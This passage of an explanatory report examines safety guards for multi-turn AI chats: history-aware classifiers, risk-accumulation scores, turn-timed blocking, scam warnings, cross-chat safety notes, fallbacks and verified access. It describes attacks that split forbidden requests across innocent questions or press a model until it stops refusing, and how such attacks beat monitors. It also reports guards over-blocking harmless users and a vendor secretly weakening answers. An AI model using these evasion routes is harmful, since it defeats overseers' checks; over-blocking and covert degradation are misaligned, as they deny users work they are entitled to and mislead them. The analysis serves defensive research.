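| Wrong harmful category | 3.7% | 30.5% | 44.6% | 50.0% |
| Benign (missed harm) | 0.9% | 7.1% | 2.6% | 1.5% |

Nearly all of the drop comes from turns that the classifier labelled harmful but put in a different category. A guard that only passes or blocks would have missed 1.5% at turn 4. The exact category also mattered little to Sheoran and Hao's defence, which added a safety note to the user's message whenever the classifier chose any harmful category. This defence cut unsafe replies at turn 4 from 78.8% to 26.6%.

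Some of the categories counted as errors may have been correct. The paper describes no new labels for the later turns, so each turn appears to keep the category of the opening question. But Sheoran and Hao report that later messages increasingly resembled requests for prescriptions, and that in 67% of the category errors, the classifier assigned the turn to unlicensed practice. If a user starts with a question about a health myth and ends by asking for a dose, the classifier's new category could be more accurate than the original label.

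The turn-1 figure of 95.5% is also uncertain. In a separate test on almost the same opening questions, the same classifier chose the correct category for about 88% of the harmful ones, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

The study can't show how history affected false blocks, because every conversation in the four-turn test was harmful. A classifier that called every message harmful would have had no misses. The published false-alarm rates, 45% for GPT-4.1-mini and 16% for Claude Sonnet, come from 100 single XSTest prompts that are safe but written to look harmful. These prompts, which include questions about killing computer processes, are poor evidence for Sheoran and Hao's conclusion that nearly half of safe patient questions would be wrongly flagged.

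With the same AI model playing the user, GPT-4.1-mini's share of unsafe replies rose from 34.8% at turn 1 to 78.8% at turn 4, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 31.8% to 4.1%. Claude increasingly replied that the user was trying to manipulate it. If a developer uses a general chat model as a guard, persistent pressure might make it block either fewer or more messages, so the developer needs to test that particular model.

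### Guards that get the whole conversation

Some tests suggest that guards do very well with the full transcript. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) reports an area under the ROC curve of about 1.0, an almost perfect ranking, for GPT-4o-mini and small versions of Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard. But the conversations were artificial, and the test was probably easy. The same one-billion-parameter Llama Guard did about as well as chance on Kang and colleagues' field-specific rules. A score for the finished transcript also doesn't show at which turn the guard would have intervened, and by the end the user may already have the harmful answer.

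Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, made a more direct comparison by replaying conversations turn by turn and scoring either the latest user message alone or all the user's messages so far. Their detector turns text into a list of numbers and checks whether it lies closer to typical harmful examples or typical harmless ones. Including the earlier messages cut the false-positive rate by 29 percentage points and the rate of missed harm by 2 points.

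The large drop in false positives makes sense because about half of the harmless conversations contained harmful or toxic words but had a harmless goal, which may be clear only from the rest of the chat. The comparison also favours giving the detector the history, because Qiu and Li chose its threshold on complete prompts. The full set of messages resembles a complete prompt much more than a single message does, and a threshold chosen for single messages might have narrowed the gap. A second classifier in the study flagged every conversation with or without history, so more text doesn't help every guard.

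Harmless background text can also make guards worse. She et al., who found that retrieved Wikipedia passages make input guards more lenient, also tested output guards. They added the passages to the prompt and left each reply unchanged. On average, the guards changed their verdicts on 8.4% of replies. The researchers checked 150 of these changes by hand and judged 64% to be for the worse.

The guards differed widely in how often they changed their verdicts. Among the input guards, Llama Guard 4 changed 24% of its verdicts on harmful prompts, and about nine in ten of those changes were mistakes. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was the second most stable of the five guards on inputs but the least stable on outputs, where it changed about 15% of its verdicts. Most of the output guards changed fewer verdicts when the added passages were random instead of relevant. Earlier turns in a chat are usually relevant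 too, so they may have the same effect, although She and colleagues didn't test this. Asking the guards to reason for longer, or warning them about the added text, helped only slightly.

Training on conversations may work better. In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) trained a chat model to write down a harmless and a harmful reading of the whole conversation before each reply, then answer, answer cautiously or decline. They had an AI model label each training conversation after every user message, based only on the conversation up to that point, so the labels could change as the conversation did, unlike those in the medical study. Averaged across seven attack methods, 14.5% of attacks succeeded against the trained model, compared with 74.9% against the original. The trained model still complied with 93.3% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects. They trained the chat model itself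 rather than a separate guard, but the same kind of labels could train a guard.

### How much history to supply

How much of the conversation the guard reads affects how much computation it needs, as well as its accuracy. For example, a guard might run after every message in a chat of 50 messages, user and assistant combined, with 200 tokens in each, and reuse no computation from earlier runs.

| Text given to the guard | Tokens processed over the chat |
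|---|---|
| Latest message | 10,000 |
| Latest two messages | 19,800 |
| Latest six messages | 57,000 |
| 200-token summary of earlier messages, plus the latest two | About 29,000, plus the cost of writing the summary |
| Everything so far | 255,000 |

A guard that caches its processing of earlier text avoids repeating most of it, so computation alone needn't rule out using the full history.

Scoring only the latest message is a poor choice for most chat products. It may be enough for most messages, but the guard can't interpret "yes, go on" or tell apart the two chats in each row of the opening table. A sensible minimum is to score each reply together with its prompt, which adds little text and has the best support from production systems. The input check runs before there is a reply, so the equivalent is to score the new message together with the previous exchange.

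Giving the guard a window of recent messages should help it judge messages that refer further back. None of these studies compares windows of different lengths, so an operator would have to find the right length by testing. A fixed window leaves out older facts even when they are still relevant. If a user mentions a restraining order in the first message and asks about office hours in the twentieth, a six-message window includes the question, which looks harmless on its own, but not the restraining order.

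A summary could preserve that fact with little extra computation, but these studies don't test summaries either. The model writing the summary would have to recognise that the restraining order was important before the question about office hours made it relevant. Giving the guard the full history avoids this problem, but the guard needs training and testing on long conversations to use it well. Otherwise it may miss a short harmful request among thousands of harmless words, or keep flagging an old message that it misjudged.

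For most products, the evidence favours giving the guard a window of several exchanges, with the message it should judge clearly marked. The operator can then decide how much the history may lower a message's score. When a user asks for a violent scene after an hour discussing a novel, lowering the score prevents many false blocks and risks little. For weapons or serious cyberattacks, a user who invents an innocent context could do much more damage. For those topics, the operator could score the latest exchange both with and without the earlier messages and use the higher score. This would produce more false blocks, so the operator would need to reset the threshold.

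An operator can compare these options without labelling a whole test set. The flip rate, the main measure in She et al., is the share of verdicts that change when the context changes. If a guard scores 10,000 messages with and without the six messages before each one, and 2% of its verdicts change, people need to read only those 200 cases to find out whether the extra history prevented more mistakes than it caused.

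## Can a guard catch harm that no single message shows?

A guard that is given the whole conversation can still miss harm if it judges only the latest message or reply. A user may ask a series of questions that are each acceptable and end up with information that the policy forbids the assistant to give. Guards trained to judge the messages together catch many of these conversations, but the published ones also block many harmless chats, and their thresholds often fail on new data.

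### Why a lower threshold doesn't help

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* calls this problem Conversational Risk Accumulation and defines it formally. Suppose a per-turn guard with threshold τ gives turn i a score gᵢ. A conversation has the problem if it violates the policy as a whole but

max(g₁, g₂, …, gₙ) < τ

The definition also requires that some score based on the earlier turns could detect the harm.

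Harm can build up over several messages. A user may split a forbidden set of instructions into innocent questions, or press the assistant until it stops refusing. Individually harmless facts about a person can together reveal where they live. The purpose of a chat can also drift, and misleading text planted early can affect later replies.

Lowering the threshold τ catches conversations whose harm no single message shows only by flagging messages that harmless users also send. Suppose a harmful result needs three pieces of information, A, B and C. Out of 100,000 chats, 10 harmful ones contain questions about all three. Of the harmless chats, 3,000 contain at least one of these questions, but only 20 contain all three.

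| Rule (invented counts) | Harmful chats flagged | Harmless chats flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag any of the three questions | 10 | 3,000 | 0.3% |
| Flag a chat that contains all three | 10 | 20 | 33% |

A per-turn guard can apply only the first rule, because it gives a question about A the same score whether or not questions about B and C came before it. In practice it would do worse than the table suggests, since it would also flag every unrelated message that scores as high as these questions. The second rule needs a record of the earlier messages, and it still flags 20 people who had good reasons to ask about all three.

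The same problem arises with pictures. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026) tested image stories whose hateful meaning is spread across a sequence of panels. It recommends that providers keep the user's inputs in order and judge their combined meaning before generating each new image.

### Blocking the reply that completes the harm

A guard that watches a whole conversation also has to decide when to act. In *One Turn Too Late*, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026) define the right moment, which they call the closure turn, as the first turn at which delivering the assistant's reply would give the user enough information to carry out the harmful aim. Miah and colleagues use training labels that similarly separate conversations heading towards harm, where the assistant can still answer the latest message safely, from disguised requests that it can't answer safely.

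TurnGate, Shen and colleagues' guard, receives the conversation so far, the new message and the assistant's draft reply, then passes or blocks the reply before the user sees it. The draft matters because one chat model may answer the same questions with general advice and another with detailed instructions. Checking drafts also lets the guard wait, since it can safely pass earlier replies if it can recognise the closure turn.

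Deciding when to act on a sequence of observations is known as a stopping problem. Shen and colleagues reward the guard for leaving a harmless chat alone and for blocking at exactly the closure turn. They give separate penalties for blocking a harmless chat, for missing the closure turn and for blocking a harmful chat too early. In one version, the penalty for an early block shrinks as the block gets closer to the closure turn:

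early penalty = c × (1 − turn blocked / closure turn)

Here is how this works for a harmful chat with closure at turn 4, using invented weights and c = 1.

| What the guard does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Blocks at turn 2 | −0.5 |
| Blocks at turn 3 | −0.25 |
| Blocks at turn 4 | +1 |
| Passes turn 4 | −2 |

To train such a guard, the researchers needed conversations with known closure turns. They took 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests in each of two subjects, chemistry and cybersecurity. An automated attacker pursued each harmful request through innocent-looking questions, choosing each one based on the previous replies. It stopped when a judge model classified the conversation as containing enough information. The same program pursued the harmless requests, which share technical vocabulary with the harmful ones. It ran 20 conversations per request, producing 8,000 harmful and 8,000 harmless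 dialogues.

A second model checked that each harmful conversation had given the user enough information to cause harm by the labelled turn, but not by the turn before. The labels are still estimates, because a user who already knows part of the answer needs fewer turns.

TurnGate is a four-billion-parameter language model. It learned first from the correct decision at each turn, then through reinforcement learning. The researchers tested it on requests they had kept out of training.

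| Guard | Harmless chats blocked | Harmful chats blocked at closure | Harmful chats blocked early | Harmful chats missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurnGate | 16.6% | 41.4% | 40.9% | 17.7% |
| TurnGate before reinforcement learning | 16.0% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 37.9% |
| Same base model, trained with one label per chat | 39.1% | 28.2% | 62.9% | 8.9% |
| GPT-5.2, user messages only | 35.2% | 29.2% | 29.6% | 41.2% |
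| GPT-5.2, full chat and drafted reply | 17.4% | 13.9% | 7.3% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3Guard | 13.7% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 78.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 99.8% |

Llama Guard 3 missed almost all the harmful conversations even though it had the full history and the drafted reply, so access to the conversation is not enough. Training with a label for each turn helped a great deal. The model trained with one label per chat missed the fewest harmful conversations, but it blocked well over a third of the harmless ones.

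The table doesn't show how much TurnGate gains from the drafted reply. GPT-5.2 missed far more harm with the replies than without them, probably because its instructions differed. With the replies, it had to judge whether the current exchange produced harmful content, while without them it had to judge whether the user's messages together led towards a harmful goal. To measure the reply's value, the researchers would have to train the same guard with and without it.

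Reinforcement learning cut missed harm by 20 percentage points, but only 7 of those points became blocks at the closure turn. The other 13 became early blocks. An early block on a harmful chat prevents the harm and inconveniences only the person attempting it. If early blocks count as successes, TurnGate stopped 82% of harmful conversations. The evidence at the time of an early block may look the same as in a harmless chat, but the false-block rate already measures how often harmless chats are blocked. TurnGate's blocks on harmful chats came about one turn before closure on average, counting blocks at the closure turn as zero turns early.

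The harmless conversations in the test are hard negatives, meaning they closely resemble harmful ones, so TurnGate should block a far smaller share of ordinary chats. But on specialist traffic, a false-block rate of 16.6% would be a serious problem. If 1 in 1,000 chats about chemistry and cybersecurity were harmful, in 100,000 such chats TurnGate would stop 82 harmful ones and block about 16,600 harmless ones.

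Training a separate guard for each subject may help. A version trained and tested only on chemistry blocked 2.6% of harmless chats and missed 11.8% of harmful ones. The cybersecurity version blocked 7.1% and missed 20.8%. Together they would wrongly block fewer than a third as many chats as the joint version and miss slightly less harm. But each did much worse on the other's subject. The chemistry version missed half of the harmful cybersecurity chats, and the cybersecurity version blocked 26% of harmless chemistry chats.

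TurnGate also fails more often when an attacker keeps trying. Shen and colleagues ran the automated attacker against the live guard and let the attacker change its approach after each block. It succeeded on 26% of harmful requests after one round of five attempts, and on nearly 68% after five rounds. Against another monitor, which infers the user's intention from the conversation and then judges whether that intention is harmful, it succeeded on about 77% after five rounds.

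### Adding up signals over a conversation

Another approach is to keep a running score and act when it crosses a threshold. *Stateful Guardrails* combines three signals.

The first is drift, which measures how far the chat has moved from its starting subject. Software turns the user's opening purpose and a summary of the current conversation into vectors (lists of numbers), and drift is 1 minus the cosine similarity between them. It is 0 when the vectors point in the same direction and 2 when they point in opposite directions.

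The second signal measures how much the assistant has revealed about each person, organisation or place. It rises steeply as a profile nears completion. If four equally sensitive facts make up a person's full profile, the signal is 1/64 after the assistant reveals one fact, 1/8 after two, 27/64 after three and 1 after all four.

The third signal rises when the assistant refuses less often than it did a few turns before. The default formula for the combined score is

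score = 0.35 × drift / 2 + 0.45 × information + 0.20 × σ(κ × fall in refusals)

where κ sets how quickly the last term responds. Suppose drift is 0.6, the assistant has revealed two of the four facts, and its refusal rate hasn't changed. The score is 0.105 + 0.056 + 0.10, or about 0.26, well below the suggested warning level of 0.45.

This formula performed little better than chance. The researchers tested it on 240 artificial conversations, each with eight user messages and half of them harmful. The area under the ROC curve was 0.60, and a threshold set to catch 90% of harmful chats also flagged two-thirds of the harmless ones. On conversations that gathered facts about a person, the area was only 0.16, so harmless chats usually scored higher than harmful ones. Those harmless chats were about famous people such as Marie Curie, so they contained more recognisable names and places than the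 harmful chats, which were about invented people.

A small neural network called CRA-Net learned to combine the signals much better, with an area of 0.99. Much of that came from memorising the wording of the examples. When another model reworded the templates used to write the conversations, the area fell to 0.83. A variant called CRA-Net DA, trained to ignore differences between types of attack, scored 0.92 with both the original and the reworded templates.

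Neither network can reliably detect a new type of attack. The original conversations contained three types of attack, and the researchers left each one out of CRA-Net's training in turn. The area for the missing type was 1.00 when it was pressure on the assistant, 0.45 when it was split-up instructions, and 0.00 when it was gathering facts about a person. In the last case, every harmless chat scored higher than every harmful one.

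Corll's formula, known as peak-plus-accumulation, needs no neural network at all, because fixed text patterns score each message. Suppose four messages score 0, 0.3, 0 and 0.5, and the two suspicious ones match different kinds of pattern, which earns a bonus of 0.15. The peak, the weighted share of suspicious messages and the bonus add up to

0.5 + 0.45 × 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.875

The threshold is 0.7, so the system blocks the chat even though no message reached 0.7 alone.

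The formula is sensitive to small changes in its settings. When Corll raised the weight on the share of suspicious messages from 0.375 to 0.40, it caught 90% of attacks instead of 77%. Many of the test attacks consisted entirely of messages that scored 0.3, so their totals rose from 0.675 to exactly 0.70. Real attacks are unlikely to be so uniform, so the increase would probably be smaller for them.

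The formula adds a bonus of 0.7 when a user sends several long, very similar messages in a row. This is enough to reach the threshold without any suspicious words, so it could also block a harmless user who repeatedly pastes in a slightly edited letter.

More importantly, the formula can only add up signs present in individual messages, so it can strengthen weak evidence but can't find harm that appears only in what the messages mean together. Corll also tried it on two sets of attacks that used innocuous language throughout, and it caught none of them.

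Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, use language models to look for that meaning. One check rates the latest message from 1 to 5. A second judges whether the conversation as a whole shows a harmful pattern, and a third judges whether the previous reply might help someone do harm. The running score is

F = R + (1 − (R − 1) / 4) × H

where R is the rating of the latest message and H combines the other two judgements. The system adds a further penalty if scores have been rising. History counts fully when the latest message looks harmless (R = 1) and not at all when the message is plainly dangerous (R = 5), since the score is already high.

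A message rated 2 scores 2 if nothing earlier was suspicious. If H were, say, 2.4, the same message would score 2 + 0.75 × 2.4 = 3.8. THRD answers normally up to a score of 2.0, answers more cautiously up to 3.5, and refuses above that.

Removing THRD's history check raised the success rate of an automated attack on the chat model Llama 3 from 1.6% to 26.1% of requests. Without THRD, the attack succeeded on 86.7%. THRD first refused at the opening message in 29% of the attacks, at the second message in 62% and later in 9%. The order of the earlier messages mattered much less than their content. In a different attack test, shuffling the history raised the attack's success rate from 0.8% to 1.2%.

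THRD's false alarm rate depended heavily on the threshold. At 1.0, the lowest rating a message can get, it flagged nearly 100% of harmless queries. At 2.0, it flagged fewer than 20%. Attack success stayed below 3% on both chat models at the 1.0 threshold, so Ma and colleagues conclude that avoiding false alarms is the harder task. They measured false alarms on harmless queries, not on long harmless conversations.

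After one refusal, THRD refuses every later message in the conversation. This cut attack success from 5.2% to 1.6%, but its main drawback is that one false alarm permanently ends a harmless chat. The test used single queries, so it can't measure that effect.

THRD is also slow, adding about 15 to 22 seconds per turn on the graphics card used in the tests. Unlike TurnGate, which checks a reply before the user receives it, THRD checks the reply afterwards, so the result can affect the next turn but can't stop a reply that completes the harm.

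### How test conversations can mislead

A guard that reads whole conversations may learn to detect the number of messages rather than harm. In the public CoSafe data, as *Stateful Guardrails* uses it, all 750 gradual attacks have three user messages and all 1,050 comparison conversations have one, so counting messages separates the two groups perfectly. The comparison group also contains many direct attacks.

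The researchers used this data to set a threshold for their three-signal formula. They then tested the formula on 120 harmless conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of real chats with ChatGPT, and it flagged all 120. Thresholds set using artificial conversations of equal length worked better in some cases.

| Detector | Data used to set the threshold | Harmless ShareGPT chats flagged |
|---|---|---|
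| Three-signal formula | CoSafe | 100% |
| Three-signal formula | Equal lengths, three types of attack | 0% |
| CRA-Net | Equal lengths, three types of attack | 20% |
| CRA-Net DA | Equal lengths, three types of attack | 0% |
| CRA-Net | Equal lengths, five types of attack | 80% |
| CRA-Net DA | Equal lengths, five types of attack | 100% |

The rows with three types of attack use the reworded conversations. For the original wording, the paper reports CRA-Net DA's false-alarm rate as 0% in the text but 60% in a table. Matching the lengths removes one shortcut, but the last two rows show that it doesn't make a threshold safe to use on real chats.

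A detector with a false-alarm rate of 0% can also be a poor one. The three-signal formula had an area under the ROC curve of only 0.08 when separating CoSafe's attacks from ShareGPT chats of the same length. Harmless chats nearly always scored higher than attacks, because people change the subject in ordinary conversation and attackers tend not to. The formula avoided false alarms on ShareGPT only because its threshold was so high.

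The researchers recommend setting the threshold on harmless real chats instead. With a threshold of 0.492, CRA-Net DA flagged none of 1,000 ShareGPT conversations and caught every attack in the artificial test set. But in the last row of the table, a threshold of 0.476 flagged every harmless chat. A change of 0.016 in the threshold, or a similar shift in the scores, could therefore raise the false-block rate from 0% to 100%.

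CRA-Net showed the same weakness on attacks written by people. It generally scored these attacks higher than harmless ShareGPT chats, with an area under the curve of 0.92. But at the threshold set on artificial conversations, it caught only 21% of the attacks and flagged 1.8% of the harmless chats. The 0.92 may also overstate how well it detects attacks, because the attacks and the harmless chats came from different collections and a detector could learn to tell the collections apart.

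A better test would use harmless conversations that come from real users and are about as long as the attacks. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) compares 537 attack conversations with 2,000 real conversations from WildChat, chosen so that both groups have a similar mix of short, medium and long chats. It also measures how many WildChat conversations are flagged when the threshold is set on 183 artificial harmless chats about subjects such as cooking and travel.

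To judge whether a guard acted in time, a tester has to mark the turn at which the harm would occur, as Shen and colleagues did. *Stateful Guardrails* reports that CRA-Net raised its alarm an average of 1.83 turns before the end of the conversation. An alarm at that point would be too late if the harmful reply came three turns before the end.

### Warning a possible victim

Sometimes the harm is aimed at the user. In *Beyond Detection*, Xu, Zafar and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could warn someone looking for a home before a scammer asked for documents or money. They wrote 240 scam conversations and 60 legitimate ones, and marked the message in each scam that made the dangerous request. Five models followed the conversations in up to five steps. At each step, the model chose to continue, verify, warn or stop, and any choice except "continue" counted as an intervention.

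The researchers also ran a smaller test with 80 job scams and 20 legitimate job offers. The table shows the scams in which each model intervened before the request, along with its false alarms in both tests.

| Model | Housing scams caught before the request | False alarms, housing | False alarms, jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 20.8% | 31.7% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 50.0% | 1.7% | 0% |
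| GPT-4o | 55.4% | 20.0% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.3% | 1.7% | 85% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught nearly every housing scam in time and raised one false alarm in 60 legitimate housing conversations. It raised false alarms in 17 of 20 legitimate conversations about jobs. Twenty conversations are too few for a precise rate, but a rise from 1.7% to 85% is far too large to be chance. An operator who tested the model on only one kind of scam could badly misjudge how it performs on another.

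When models intervened in housing scams, they usually did so before the request. Four of the five models either made all their interventions before it or made none. The fifth, Llama 3.1-8B, intervened in 58 scams, 50 of them before the request. The remaining problem was scams that the models never questioned.

The four models that intervened at all when checking step by step did so in fewer scams, by 24 to 37 percentage points, when they saw each housing conversation only once, in full. GPT-4o's false alarm rate also fell, from 20% to zero. Repeated checks give a model more chances to catch a scam and more chances to be wrong, as they do for a per-turn guard. But the number of checks wasn't the only difference between the two versions, since the step-by-step models could also see their own earlier answers.

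The scammers' messages were fixed in advance, so the test doesn't show what happens when a scammer responds to a warning. Xu and colleagues also counted a request to verify something as an intervention. Such a request interrupts a legitimate rental much less than an instruction to stop, so a false alarm of this kind is milder than a false block.

### Notes that carry over between chats

Harm can also span several conversations. Someone might say in one chat that they want to hurt a person and ask an ordinary-looking question about that person in another. A guard that keeps no information from earlier chats would miss the connection.

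OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes safety summaries, short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them, and ChatGPT uses them in later conversations only when they bear on a serious safety concern. The notes cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. They inform ChatGPT's own judgement and don't act as a separate guard. ChatGPT may respond by calming the situation, withholding details or suggesting safer alternatives.

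OpenAI measured how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response in conversations written to imitate high-risk situations.

| Improvement in safe responses | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Within one long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Across several conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% | 52% |

OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates or say whether the improvements are relative or in percentage points. If the starting rate was 40%, a 50% improvement could mean a new rate of 60% or 90%. The company also trained ChatGPT to recognise warning signs and use context more carefully, so the notes may account for only part of the improvement. The test conversations were deliberately difficult, so the gains on ordinary traffic could be quite different.

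The evidence on false alarms is weaker. Users showed no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without the notes, but a preference test would almost certainly miss a problem that made ChatGPT needlessly cautious with one user in 10,000. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. An inaccurate note could affect several of a person's later chats, while a per-turn guard's mistake may affect only one.

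These notes also create a privacy risk. Even a one-sentence record that someone has talked about suicide is highly sensitive. OpenAI says it doesn't use the notes for general personalisation and keeps them only for a limited time, but doesn't say how long. Keeping them longer would help ChatGPT recognise danger that develops over months, but would also expose more private information to a leak or misuse. OpenAI may extend the method to biology and cybersecurity, where a note could record a researcher's confidential work.

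Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI прагне перевершити Anthropic за допомогою нових засобів захисту конфіденційності клієнтів*, reports that Anthropic's 30-day retention policy alarmed companies that handle confidential data. In August 2026, OpenAI announced an alternative for selected customers called Private Safety Processing, an automated system that looks for misuse across several conversations. OpenAI says the system stores no customer data. Any system that connects two conversations has to carry some information from the first to the second, so the privacy of OpenAI's system depends on what that information contains, who holds it and for how long.

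## What should happen when a guard fires?

When a message scores above the threshold, the software can respond in several ways, and the harm from a mistake depends on which one the operator has chosen.

| Response | What happens | Cost to a wrongly flagged user |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The user gets no answer | Has to reword the request or look elsewhere |
| Pause | The chat stops until the user edits the message or picks another model | Lost time, and guessing which words caused the flag |
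| Fallback | A less capable model answers | A longer wait and perhaps a worse answer |
| Partial answer | The model gives general information and leaves out risky details | May lack the detail they needed |
| Crisis resources | The reply includes a helpline or similar service | Usually slight, though some people feel misunderstood |
| Human review | A member of staff reads the conversation | Loss of privacy |
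| Account action | The operator suspends or bans the user | Loss of the service and perhaps of saved work |

A product can use several of these at once. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) explains that ChatGPT directs people who express suicidal intent to a helpline, such as 988 in the United States or Samaritans in the UK. If a classifier flags a reply as breaking the model's safety training, the system blocks it. OpenAI also trained GPT-5 to give partial or general answers where full detail could be unsafe. When the company detects a user planning to harm someone else, a small team reads the conversation and can ban the account. OpenAI may tell the police if the threat is imminent. As of August 2025, it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing users' privacy.

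### One score, several thresholds

Under the cost rule, a response that burdens harmless users less should have a lower threshold. An operator can therefore set several thresholds on one calibrated score. In the invented example below, a cybersecurity guard scores 500 out of 100,000 messages at 0.05 or higher.

| Score | Response | Harmful messages | Harmless messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.3 | Fallback | 40 | 360 |
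| 0.3 to 0.9 | Refusal | 40 | 40 |
| 0.9 and above | Refusal and human review | 19 | 1 |

If the operator refused everything scoring above 0.05, 401 harmless messages would get no answer. With three thresholds, a weaker model answers 360 of them, and staff read only one harmless user's conversation. But 40 harmful requests also go to the weaker model, which might help with some of them.

Acting against an account requires more evidence than a count of flags, because the same people get false flags repeatedly. If a guard wrongly flags 4% of a security engineer's harmless messages, the engineer would get about 20 false flags in 500 harmless messages. A rule that banned anyone with ten flags would ban the engineer, so a person should read the flagged messages before the operator acts against an account.

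The response to the same message can also depend on who sends it. Anthropic is adding "account trust signals" to its safeguards for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 to reduce false blocks.

### How Anthropic's fallback works

If someone using Fable 5.1 in the Claude app asks a question about molecular design and the biology guard flags it, Claude reruns the request on Opus 5 in the same conversation. The user sees a notice that the model has switched, and a label on the answer shows which model wrote it. The model picker then stays on Opus 5 for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back, so a later question about a spreadsheet would also go to Opus 5.

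Anthropic chooses the second model according to the subject and the model in use.

| Model in use | Biology | Cybersecurity | Developing advanced AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 or 5.1 | Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | An Opus model |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5 | No fallback | Opus 4.8 | No fallback |

The second model has its own guard, which may also block the request. If it does, the user can edit the message and try again. On Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning get no fallback.

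Users who would rather reword an ambiguous sentence than accept a weaker answer can turn off automatic switching. A flag then pauses the conversation, and the user can either edit the message for the original model or send it unchanged to a weaker one. Automatic switching suits users who don't want to be interrupted.

For developers who build their own products on Claude, fallback is off until they configure it. They can accept the model that Anthropic recommends for each subject or choose up to three models themselves. If the fallback model is overloaded, the user gets a refusal, so developers need enough capacity for the number of flags they expect. Bricken and colleagues also warn that features such as a "retry" button often build their own requests and can omit the fallback setting. A flagged question might then get an answer in the main chat but a refusal when the user presses "retry".

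A false block can also cost money. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, Anthropic did not charge for requests that a guard blocked before the reply began. By September, it was charging for such blocks in biology, AI development and distillation, the subjects with its lowest false-positive rates. It did this to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. Cybersecurity blocks remained free if they came before any output. When a guard stops a reply midway, Anthropic charges for the input and for the text already written. It also charges for the fallback answer, at the second model's rates. A biologist with a harmless question may therefore pay for a blocked attempt as well as for the answer.

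Anthropic compensates developers for one cost of switching models. A model normally keeps its processing of a long conversation in a cache, but a new model has to process the conversation again. At launch, storing it in the new model's cache normally cost 1.25 or 2 times the standard input price, but after a fallback, Anthropic charged 10% of the standard price. For a 100,000-token conversation, the developer would pay for the equivalent of 10,000 tokens instead of at least 125,000.

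### Appeals and verified access

People who think a guard wrongly blocked them can report it through a feedback button. Anthropic uses these reports to narrow the safeguards, which may help later users but doesn't get the sender an answer. Someone whose ordinary work keeps triggering the guard needs a lasting exemption.

In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton describes how Claude Code blocked a request with an error message that gave the reason, suggested editing the message or switching models, and linked to an application form. A few days after Helton applied, Anthropic approved access for "dual-use cybersecurity activities".

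That scheme has since grown into three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes. The tiers cover Anthropic's Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, but not Fable.

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Malware analysis, responding to attacks, confirming vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations | Two days |
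| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests, developing exploits | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users | None |

Verification lets an operator raise the threshold for people who are less likely to misuse the answers, without raising it for everyone else. It confirms a person's identity and work, but it doesn't show how they will use a particular answer, and a thief could take over a verified account. Anthropic therefore requires security measures such as multi-factor authentication, and it generally keeps members' data to look for misuse.

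Applicants give up some privacy in exchange for fewer blocks. Individuals must show government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* guidance requires human review of automated flags by default and lists reasons for rejecting organisations, such as being unable to confirm who they are. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, and approved ones may still face some false blocks.

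Biologists need similar schemes because better classifiers don't solve the problem of how to handle dual-use research. Even after the August retraining, Fable 5's guard still blocked work in virology and toxicology, as Constantin reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Anthropic now has a verification programme for life science organisations. OpenAI acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers, and offers special access to selected institutions that have service agreements with it. A student or independent researcher outside such an institution would still face the standard guard.

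### Answers weakened without notice

Fable 5 originally had another response to a flag, which users were not supposed to notice. Its system card, quoted in Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026), explained that the model would give less effective help with developing advanced AI models, including work such as designing AI chips or building the systems that train large models. Anthropic would not notify users or switch them to another model. Instead, it would make the answers less useful by altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activations, or using a small amount of additional training. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

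Anthropic said it restricted this work because recent models could speed up the development of their successors, and because its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models. In a later statement, quoted in Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), it said it kept the safeguard secret because people can probe a visible one, which therefore takes time to make robust. It said an invisible safeguard can have a narrower target, which let the company release the model quickly "with very few false positives".

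This argument has some merit. If a guard shows when it has fired, an attacker can try different wordings until one gets through. The operator may respond by also blocking messages that come close to the forbidden subject, which blocks more harmless requests. An attacker who can't tell whether the guard fired learns much less from each attempt.

But hiding the intervention also makes each false positive more harmful. An engineer who gets a refusal can reword the question or use another model, but one who unknowingly gets a weakened answer may spend days trying to make it work, or conclude that a sound idea has failed. Users who don't know about the error are also unlikely to report it, so Anthropic would have had fewer complaints to use in checking whether false positives were rare.

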